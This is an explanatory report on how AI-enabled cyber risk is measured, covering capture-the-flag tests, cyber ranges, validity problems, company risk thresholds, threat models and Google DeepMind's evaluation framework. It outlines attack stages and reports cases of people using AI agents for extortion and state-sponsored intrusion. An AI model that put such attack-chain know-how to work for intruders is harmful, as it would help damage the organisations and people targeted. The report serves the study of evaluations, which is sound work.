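# Measuring AI-enabled cyber risk: test environments, their validity and their limits

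## Capability, threat, risk and what makes a test valid

AI cyber evaluations test how well an AI model can attack computer systems or help a person attack them. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and some governments run their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that every member has published a framework for managing severe risks from its models, and that all of these frameworks treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The companies use these frameworks to set thresholds. If an evaluation shows that a model has crossed one, the company may have to test it further, add safeguards or restrict its release.

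Most of the thresholds concern capability, meaning what a model can do under stated test conditions. But people worry about risk, which combines the expected frequency of a harm with its size. The Forum explains that a risk threshold would address this worry directly, but future cyber harm is very hard to estimate reliably, while a company can test a model's capabilities now. So the companies measure capability and infer something about risk. The quality of that inference depends on the test and on many factors that no test includes.

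### Agents and test environments

A language model on its own only reads and writes text. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps. It issues a command, reads what the computer returns, and chooses the next command. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Testers set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one).

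The same model can do badly with a poor scaffold and well with a better one. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers have no common standard for this, which makes it hard to compare results across companies.

Much of the testing uses capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles in a format that testers often borrow from human hacking competitions. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a program or on a machine, and the model solves the puzzle by finding it. Marking is easy, since the model either produces the string or doesn't. The tasks are somewhat artificial because the tester tells the model exactly what to look for, whereas a real attacker has to work out what is worth looking for.

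A cyber range is a more elaborate test environment. It simulates a network of several machines, sometimes with realistic security controls, in which an agent can safely attempt an attack of many steps. The builders may deliberately include a way in, called a planted route, so that they know a solution exists. They may also include an active defender, a person or system that detects and responds to an attack in progress. Puzzles and ranges can both reach saturation, the point at which models score so high that the test can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

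### The stages of an attack

Researchers usually describe which part of an attack a test covers using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from real-world observations. Its two main levels are tactics, which are attackers' goals, and techniques, which are the ways they pursue those goals. MITRE lists fifteen tactics for attacks on organisations' networks.

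| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning |
| Resource development | Set up what the operation will need |
| Initial access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, and make actions look normal |
| Defense impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
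| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the victim's systems fit together |
| Lateral movement | Move through those systems |
| Collection | Gather the data that matters to the goal |
| Command and control | Communicate with compromised machines |
| Exfiltration | Take the data out |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

An attack need not involve all fifteen tactics or follow the order of the table. Older papers list fourteen because MITRE split "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment only in the spring of 2026, as recorded in the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE also keeps adding to the catalogue. By the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it held 227 techniques for this domain, and MITRE had added techniques that rely on AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government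 infrastructure.

### From capability to risk

A model's ability to find a certain type of software flaw is a capability, but it may not help an attacker who already has a tool that finds the same flaw. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than without it, so measuring it requires a comparison. In a controlled trial, researchers typically split participants at random into two groups, give one the model and the other a search engine or existing tools, and set both the same tasks.

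Uplift matters only if somebody would use it to do harm. A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, the stages of their attack, and where AI would help them. A bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service could get the same help from an AI model and do very different things with it.

Risk combines capability and threat. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) uses a standard account from a textbook by Rausand and Haugen, which divides risk assessment into three parts. Hazard identification specifies how something could go wrong, in this case through a particular misuse of a model. Frequency analysis estimates how often that will happen, and consequence analysis estimates how bad it will be.

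Two models with the same test score can pose very different risks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Models A and B each solve 60 of the same 100 test tasks, and 2% of real attempts to break into a company succeed with either model. Model A is available only through a monitored service and needs a scaffold that few people can build, so attackers make 500 attempts a year with it. Model B is free to download and comes with an easy-to-use tool, so attackers make 20,000 attempts a year. That gives 10 break-ins a year with A and 400 with B. If each break-in costs the victim $50,000, the expected annual losses are $500,000 for A and $20 million for B, which is 40 times as much.

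Risk also depends on the consequences of a break-in and on what would have happened without the model, neither of which changes the test score of 60. Suppose the few people who can use A are skilled crews who attack hospitals and factories, where a break-in costs $5 million. A's expected losses rise to $50 million, and A is now the more dangerous model. Some of the break-ins, however, would have happened anyway. If B's users would have managed 360 of their 400 break-ins with older tools, B has added only 40, or $2 million in losses. If A's crews would have managed 4 of their 10, A has added 6, or $30 million.

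### The case against reading risk off a score

In a February 2025 paper, Lukošiūtė and Swanda of the technology company Cisco criticised a habit in the research literature of reporting that a model had completed an offensive task and presenting this as direct evidence of risk. They argue that such a test covers only part of a risk assessment. Choosing the task identifies a hazard, and scoring the model on it shows how reliably the model would perform if someone used it that way, which is one factor in the hazard's frequency. The test does not show whether anyone would use the model that way or what would follow.

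For the missing part of frequency, they propose four factors that drive attackers to adopt a tool. The first is cost, because criminals who want money will use a tool that makes their existing business cheaper. The second is scale, because a tool that lets a crew pursue thousands of victims at once appeals to both criminals and states. The third is accessibility, because opportunists with little training will use only what is easy to use. The fourth is whether the tool helps an attack evade existing defences, or at least does not make it easier to detect.

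The scheme has three factors for consequences. The first is the attacker's profile, in particular whether a capable group that wants to cause great harm would find the tool attractive. The second is novelty, since defenders have no measures ready for an attack that was impossible before. The third is that a tool may increase the number of attackers by letting unskilled people do what once took expertise. This last factor overlaps with accessibility, because more attackers mean more attacks, which is a matter of frequency. Anyone who put numbers into the scheme would have to avoid counting the same effect twice.

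Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried the scheme on the use of ordinary chat assistants as helpers in an attack. They wrote 100 realistic technical questions, phrased neutrally, as a working attacker might ask them, and put them to three models of the time. GPT-4 complied with 99% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 93% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 90%. Correct answers were much rarer, at 52%, 55% and 33% respectively. Despite the high compliance, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because the assistants sped up known techniques only a little, did not let attackers scale up dramatically and were of limited use to a complete novice.

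That rating rests on judgement. The paper had no data on how many attackers asked such questions or what came of the answers, and its questions covered neither initial access nor lateral movement, two tactics that matter a great deal in a network attack. It describes the results as preliminary and predicts that accuracy will rise with better models. It adds that a freely downloadable model with much higher accuracy and no safety training might change the assessment. The moderate rating therefore applies to the models of 2024, but the finding that a model can score highly and pose only a modest risk remains relevant to later ones. Numerical risk models are meant to replace such judgements with explicit estimates.

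Lukošiūtė and Swanda use adversarial examples, images altered just enough to make a computer misread them, to show that researchers can misdirect their effort for years. The 2013 paper that launched the subject has more than 18,000 citations. But people who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the mathematically optimised versions to cause harm in a working system.

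One objection, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss, is that nobody can predict which capabilities will become dangerous. A change in technology or circumstances can make an unattractive method attractive, so evaluators should track capabilities broadly and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda grant that their list of factors is incomplete, but answer that researchers with limited time must set priorities somehow. The objection is stronger than they allow, at least for decisions about release, because evidence of adoption arrives only after people have had the model for a while. A company deciding whether to release a model has little to go on besides capability tests, some uplift trials and its threat models.

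### What happened with phishing

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords or money, or to open a harmful file. Language models can write fluent text at almost no cost, but reported phishing did not surge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recount that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center saw no notable increase in reports in 2023 over 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), a non-profit that counts phishing attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away internet domain names.

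Lukošiūtė and Swanda cautiously concluded that writing was probably not what held phishers back, because losing free domain names seemed to hurt them more than gaining free AI writing tools helped them. Phishing operations still need infrastructure and expertise, and people could already write the emails without AI. However, slow adoption of AI could have produced the same figures.

Later evidence supports them on volume. APWG (2026) counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, against 3.76 million in 2024. However, APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) recorded 425,808 attacks in June 2026, the highest monthly figure since April 2023, though still well below that month's 597,789. These counts may be too low because mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding suspicious messages to APWG.

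Attackers' use of AI writing has grown since Lukošiūtė and Swanda described it as low. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks estimated that AI produces more than half of all spam. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and have not changed their strategies. Spam is a wider category than phishing, but the finding fits the idea that cheaper writing improves attackers' messages without expanding their operations.

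Data on harm are harder to interpret. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), complaints of phishing and spoofing (posing as someone else) fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $18.7 million to $70.0 million to $215.8 million. The yearly figures may not be comparable. People over 60 filed under 1% of the phishing complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025, and a jump that large looks more like a change in how the complaints came in or how the FBI recorded them than a change in crime. The figures therefore may not show that attacks became fewer and far more damaging, as one would expect if messages had become more convincing.

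The figures also do not link the losses to AI. Only 803 of the 2025 phishing complaints mention AI, with losses of $10.3 million, but many victims would not know it had been used, as the FBI observes about investment scams. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million lost in all complaints that mention AI. The FBI describes swindlers using AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to fake celebrity endorsements. If these complaints are representative, researchers who tested whether models could write a good phishing email were studying one of the less costly uses of AI.

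### Three kinds of validity

They may also have been testing for the wrong quality. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that some scammers deliberately make their emails easy to see through, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. A polished email would be less useful to these scammers, so a test that rewards polish would not measure usefulness to them.

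This is a failure of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The construct is the quality behind the score, such as skill at phishing, that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) stresses that validity depends on the claim the test is used to support, as well as on the test itself. Its example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result is reasonable evidence that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, a high score on capture-the-flag puzzles is good evidence that a model can solve more such puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it could rob a bank.

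Internal validity concerns whether a score reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test. Many capture-the-flag tasks come from past competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may have read those solutions in training. It can then produce the flag from memory without solving the task. Faults can also lower a score, because even an excellent model will fail if a machine in the test crashes or the flag is missing.

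External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to conditions outside the test. The Forum's example is a cyber range with no defenders, where an agent can keep trying different actions and setting off alarms without being stopped. At a company with a good security team, the same behaviour might get the agent removed within an hour, so the range result would overstate the danger. Tests can also understate the danger. Testers try a model with only one or a few scaffolds, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that real attackers might build a better one. Some researchers have begun to check directly how well results carry over, but readers cannot tell from a score alone which error is larger.

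## Why the measurement of AI risk is called immature

In an established field of measurement, people know how far to trust a number. A breath test for drivers, for example, measures an exactly defined quantity, the amount of alcohol in a given volume of breath. Police officers follow a set procedure, and laboratories check the devices and know how far off a reading is likely to be. Studies of crashes show how danger rises with alcohol, which gives lawmakers a reason to set the legal limit at one level rather than another. People who test AI models have made some progress on definitions, procedures and error, but very little on working out how test results relate to real harm.

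*We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) was an early call for better evaluations, or "evals". It was published by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models. Apollo compared the field to aviation, where pioneers in the first years of the twentieth century were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably. The industry worked out informal norms from about 1920 to 1950, and had detailed, statistically backed safety rules only after about 1960. Apollo put the testing of dangerous AI capabilities near the beginning of this path. It wrote that researchers in a mature field could say exactly what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, whether the results hold under other conditions and on a second run, what statistical guarantee they give, and how well they predict the behaviour of future systems.

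Some researchers who already worked on AI evaluation had reservations. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported Apollo's message but warned of the danger of repeating existing work. Psychologists have spent decades measuring traits that cannot be observed directly, such as personality, and the idea of construct validity comes from them.

### What the scores stand for

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests leading AI models for the US government. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by CAISI staff Keller, Steed and Bergman, says that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. For instance, researchers may give a model a set of maths problems and then make claims about its "mathematical reasoning".

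In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how common such problems are. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 445 that introduced a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these papers and found that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of the ability under test, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned an ability that researchers define in many ways or in no clear way. About two benchmarks in five therefore had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

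The choice of tasks can unintentionally change what a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle harder arithmetic.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers academic benchmarks of every kind, not just cyber tests, and stops in 2024.

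Researchers can also investigate what a benchmark measures by comparing it with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these benchmarks should agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

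An invented example shows why both checks matter. Suppose one hacking test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a second hacking test ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, and a maths test ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Spearman's rank correlation, a common measure of agreement, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The squared differences between the two hacking tests add up to 4, so their correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Those between the first hacking test and the maths test add up to 2, so their correlation is 0.9. The first hacking test agrees well with the second but even better with the maths test, so it may mostly reflect general ability.

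Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made this kind of comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since their rankings often agreed as closely across subjects, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within one. The accuracy score on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model.

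A broad word like "bias" may cover several separate things, so weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues left out multi-turn tasks, so their results do not apply directly to hacking agents. But the results do give evaluators a reason to check whether a "cyber" score reflects skill at cyberattacks or just general ability.

### How far evaluators agree on procedure

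In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for people who run automated benchmarks. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyze and report the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". CAISI took comments until the end of March and asked readers, among other things, which practices in the draft were established and which were still emerging.

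NIST released another draft in August. According to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests. That may produce more relevant tests, but it will not make their results easier to compare.

Governments are also trying to agree on how to evaluate AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has nine countries and the European Union as members. Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from a 2025 meeting. Evaluators should set their objective before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and decide whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its typical performance. They should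 check for faults, for example by reading transcripts, report each evaluation separately, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. They should also strengthen validity by giving uncertainty estimates and using realistic scaffolds, and consider different languages and cultures.

The members did not settle whether evaluations should start from a risk model, an account of how what is being tested could lead to harm. They also left open what evaluators with limited money and time should do first, and how much they should publish when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The remaining open questions were how flexible report templates should be and how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone. These gaps are large for cyber risk because two laboratories could follow all eight principles and still test different abilities, with different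 scaffolds and token budgets, and reach different verdicts on the same model.

A more detailed guide, the network's *Best Practice*, followed in July 2026. Some of its most specific advice is about elicitation. Evaluators who adjust their prompts on the same tasks used for the final score will get an inflated score, because they have fitted the prompts to those tasks. The guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests keeping a few tasks for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score.

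The guide covers only existing tests that a computer can score automatically. It leaves out uplift studies, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, the building of new tests and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out tests of agents and refers readers to other documents, although it says many of its practices apply to agents. These omissions include most of the methods that matter for cyber risk.

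The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluators to show that their tests are internally and externally valid and that others can reproduce the results. However, a large part of external validity is how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and Keller and colleagues still list this as an open question.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently to the leading models. Organisations make different assumptions about attackers, allow them different numbers of attempts and judge success differently. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that no widely accepted frameworks exist for evaluating how well AI performs offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking how that changes. The National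 Academies, which advise the US government, published this as a rapid expert consultation without formal findings, so it is informed opinion rather than a systematic review.

### How large the error is

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. The uncertainty can be large. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of those that matter. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If the evaluator has used 75 of the tasks for tuning and the model solves 15 of the remaining 25, the interval runs from about 41% to 79%. A company that had set a limit of 65% could not tell from either result whether the model's true success rate was below it. Evaluators can avoid an inflated score by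 keeping some tasks out of tuning, but they then need many more tasks to keep the result precise.

These intervals are often too narrow because the formula assumes that the tasks were drawn at random. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used random sampling even in part, and 12.3% consisted entirely of tasks taken from whatever data were easy to get. NIST has tested statistical models that estimate uncertainty more efficiently, but no formula can make up for tasks that are unlike the ones that matter. On saturated benchmarks, which made up 29 of 60 in a study that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, the error may be as large as the gap between the leading models' scores.

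The wording or format of a question can also change a model's score. Apollo Research cites work from 2023 in which small changes to prompt format shifted the accuracy of some freely available models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic saw a shift of about 5 points after changes as small as relabelling the answers from (A) to (1). These figures are old, and evaluators can reduce the problem by trying many prompts or training the model further on the format.

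Testers may also fail to find out what a model can do, which is a harder problem. Aircraft engineers mostly need to show that a plane will work safely within stated limits of speed, weight and weather, while AI evaluators often want to show that no method could get a model to do a certain thing. Each new method can overturn such a claim. In late 2023 Google used a new prompting technique to report a record score for its Gemini Ultra model on a well-known exam-style benchmark. Within days Microsoft narrowly beat that score with a different technique. Since new techniques can raise scores this quickly, a tester's failure to get a dangerous result is weak evidence that an attacker would fail too.

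### Whether scores predict outcomes

Evaluators would have less need to argue over definitions if their scores reliably predicted what happens in the world, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive validity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It calls research on measuring AI capabilities and their real-world effects "immature and fragmented". It gives three reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to, models that score well can still behave badly in use, and testers cannot anticipate everything users will try.

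One of its examples is a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so a company that looked only at the scores would have missed the change.

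That study concerned conversation, where researchers can ask a model thousands of questions and count the errors. Cyberattacks are harder to count. The National Academies began their consultation from the premise that cybersecurity lacks reliable metrics, with or without AI. For example, much of the movement in the FBI's phishing figures may be due to a change in how complaints were made or recorded. An evaluator calibrating a model's score against attack figures would therefore be comparing two uncertain numbers.

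Better crime statistics would not entirely solve the problem. If a company withholds a model because it scored too high, nobody learns what attackers would have done with it. If the company releases the model with extra safeguards and few attacks follow, the safeguards may have worked or the test may have overestimated the danger. The worst outcomes, like serious nuclear accidents, are too rare to provide much data.

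### Why the weakness matters for decisions

The worry about all this takes the form of a short argument:

1. Decisions about whether to release or restrict a model depend on thresholds.
2. Nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold without a valid measurement.
3. Valid measurement of AI risk is not yet established.

These decisions therefore rest on measurements whose validity nobody has established. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, wrote in 2025 that the current approach to evaluations might not be mature enough for the role people expected it to play.

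Release decisions depend only partly on thresholds. Bengio and colleagues say that highly consequential release decisions rest partly on evaluations, which leaves room for commercial pressure and general judgement. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that xAI, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had yet to specify any cyber thresholds as of January 2026.

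Where thresholds exist, their wording makes them hard to test against. One of OpenAI's concerned a model that could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Microsoft's referred to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low or medium skill. The companies would have to decide what "reasonably" and "meaningful" mean before any test could show that a model had crossed either threshold. The start-up Magic was more exact, and included a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding previously unknown flaws. But to apply that threshold, Magic would need to know the cost with and without the model.

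Meta began with the harm it wanted to prevent, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. It then named the ability that would make this possible, solving complex capture-the-flag tasks as reliably as a professional. That ability is much easier to test, but someone would have to show that success at these tasks predicts success against the network. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios and are only weakly connected to empirical evidence.

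Evaluators can already support narrow claims about which puzzles a model solves. But a risk threshold requires claims about how much harm the model would cause, and valid measurement is less established for those.

### What defenders of current tests can answer

Current methods are better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that it lacks one. If an agent breaks into a realistic network, and evaluators rule out cheating and faults in the test, then it has that capability under those conditions, even if its average score is imprecise. A failure is harder to interpret, because a better scaffold or a larger token budget might have turned it into a success. Passing an easy test proves little, however, so Open Philanthropy wanted harder tests that could do more to confirm serious risks.

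Coding performance and reports of real attacks also suggest that AI agents are becoming more capable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Jackson and colleagues recount two of Anthropic's investigations from 2025. In the earlier case, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In November, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own.

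A fault in one benchmark is unlikely to explain why scores are rising on several, so the agreement is good evidence that capability is rising. It is weaker evidence about how high the risk has become, because the benchmarks could all show an increase while understating the level. Their scores may also rise together because they all reflect the same general ability, as the results of Desai and colleagues suggest.

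Some forecasts of benchmark scores have proved accurate, which is another defence of the tests. Predictable scores are not just noise, and Apollo Research counted the ability to make predictions about future systems among the marks of a mature field. But a forecaster could predict next year's capture-the-flag scores exactly and still not know how many companies attackers will break into. Accurate forecasts of the number of companies breached would be much stronger evidence that the tests measure risk.

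Perhaps the best reply is that decisions cannot wait until the science is mature. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful policies, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies are in a similar position, because if they delay restrictions until the tests improve, they release models without those restrictions in the meantime. People who make this reply can use the measurements while accepting that they are immature. Jackson and colleagues, for example, recommend combining several types of evaluation with evidence about attackers and the effects of attacks.

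Decision-makers who follow this advice still have to allow for the error. In the example with a limit of 65%, the model that solved 60 of 100 tasks may already be over the limit, and an attacker with a better scaffold might get better results from it than the testers did. A cautious company would set its limit low enough to allow for both possibilities, or add safeguards before a model reached the limit.

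## Threat models: deciding what a test should represent

Evaluators cannot test a model against every possible attack, so they pick a few and build tests to represent them. If they pick badly, even a precise score is of little use. A threat model sets out their choice so that others can question it. It describes the attacker, the goal and the stages of the attack. Evaluators also need to know which stage holds the attacker back today, and what they would expect to observe if AI made that stage easier.

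### From an attacker to a test

Suppose a company worries about a crew of three moderately skilled criminals who extort money from mid-sized firms. Its analysts estimate that one attack takes the crew 25 working days: 3 to choose and study a victim, 4 to get in, 14 to move through the network to the machines that matter, and 4 to copy the data and make the demand. Moving through the network is the bottleneck. To test whether the AI model being tested eases it, the company could build a simulated network, ask people of similar skill to reach a particular server, and give half of them the model. If those with the model take half as long as the others, it has eased the bottleneck. A model that writes good phishing emails but doesn't shorten this step has not.

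The size of the bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up the whole attack. If a stage takes a fraction p of the total effort and AI makes it s times as fast, the attack takes 1 − p + p/s of the original effort. The bottleneck here takes 14 of the 25 days, so p is 0.56, and doubling the speed of that stage leaves 72% of the effort, or 18 days. If a model instead got the crew into the network instantly, the attack would still take 21 days. The bottleneck can also move. If AI cut the 14 days to 2, the attack would take 13 days, and the evaluators would need a different test because getting in and making the demand would account for 8 of them.

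The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives AI companies a procedure for building threat models. Companies should lay out the attack step by step, using an existing scheme such as ATT&CK, and write down what they assume about the attacker's tools, skills and resources. They typically begin with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and develop detailed scenarios that could lead to them. Then they look for the steps at which an attacker would need AI or gain a lot from it. They should revise the whole model as new incidents come to light.

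Written assumptions are valuable because outsiders can dispute specific ones. To find bottlenecks, the Forum recommends checking whether a model can do five things significantly better than other available resources: help plan an attack, find an unknown flaw and a way to exploit it, develop complex malware, gain higher permissions, and attack a well-protected target on its own. It adds that a single result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

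The guidance is weaker on the last step, turning a threat model into a test. It recommends only that companies consider linking the two, and its example of a suitable benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software. Programming skill helps an attacker, but the benchmark includes no attacks, so a company that relied on it would not be testing the threats in its threat model, however carefully it had described them.

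The Frontier Model Forum also points out gaps in its members' thresholds. Most of the thresholds concern attackers with little skill, and they generally do not cover skilled, well-resourced groups, which might gain less from AI but could do the most harm. Companies also have not settled whether to count the help a model gives to one attacker or its combined effect on many. Measuring the average improvement per person in a trial is not enough to determine the combined effect, because a small improvement for 10,000 novices may matter more than a large one for a single group.

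### Google DeepMind's framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, covers every step from records of attacks to test scores. Some stages of an attack have always been expensive (finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months), which has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. The paper's main concern is that AI could make those stages cheap. It proposes tracking this the way statisticians track inflation, by choosing a basket of typical attacks and measuring how AI changes the cost of each.

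They filled the basket first. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from a Google dataset on how known hacking groups from over 20 countries had used its Gemini models. They combined these with records of past breaches and chose attacks that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. The result was seven typical attack chains:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
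- denial of service, which makes a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets the database behind a website
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use previously unknown flaws

These types overlap, since a ransomware attack may well begin with a phishing email. The figure of 12,000 is not a count of break-ins, because many of the listed examples are requests for help with tasks such as researching a published flaw or making a fraudulent email more persuasive.

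Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, using the Cyberattack Chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven phases. They picked thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what each phase would cost to repeat. The experts were to assume that a Google security specialist of median skill was doing the work without AI. They gave ranges for the days of labour and for other expenses, and a second expert then commented on each estimate or compared it with their own. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

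| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 of 13 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools for the attack | 9 of 13 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 of 13 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run them | 4 of 13 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 of 13 | 3.2% |
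| Command and control | Communicates with compromised machines | 3 of 13 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 of 13 | 17.6% |

The averages rest on few cases. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, a vast espionage campaign.

The choice of attacker is a bigger problem. A novice might never get past a step that a Google specialist finishes in an afternoon, so the steps that take the specialist longest may not be the ones that stop a novice. Yet most of the industry's thresholds concern novices. All thirteen attacks also did great damage or could have, so the survey shows where successful attackers spent their effort but not where unsuccessful ones gave up. A defender could learn more from the failures about what AI might change.

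For their tests, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the library of a company called Pattern Labs. Some required the model to find and use a flaw in a single machine or service, some to avoid detection, and some to pursue a broader goal in a small simulated network. The model had 30 turns per challenge and one command per turn.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often got the details of a command wrong, fell back on generic strategies, or kept trying small variations of a failed approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers any breakthrough capability.

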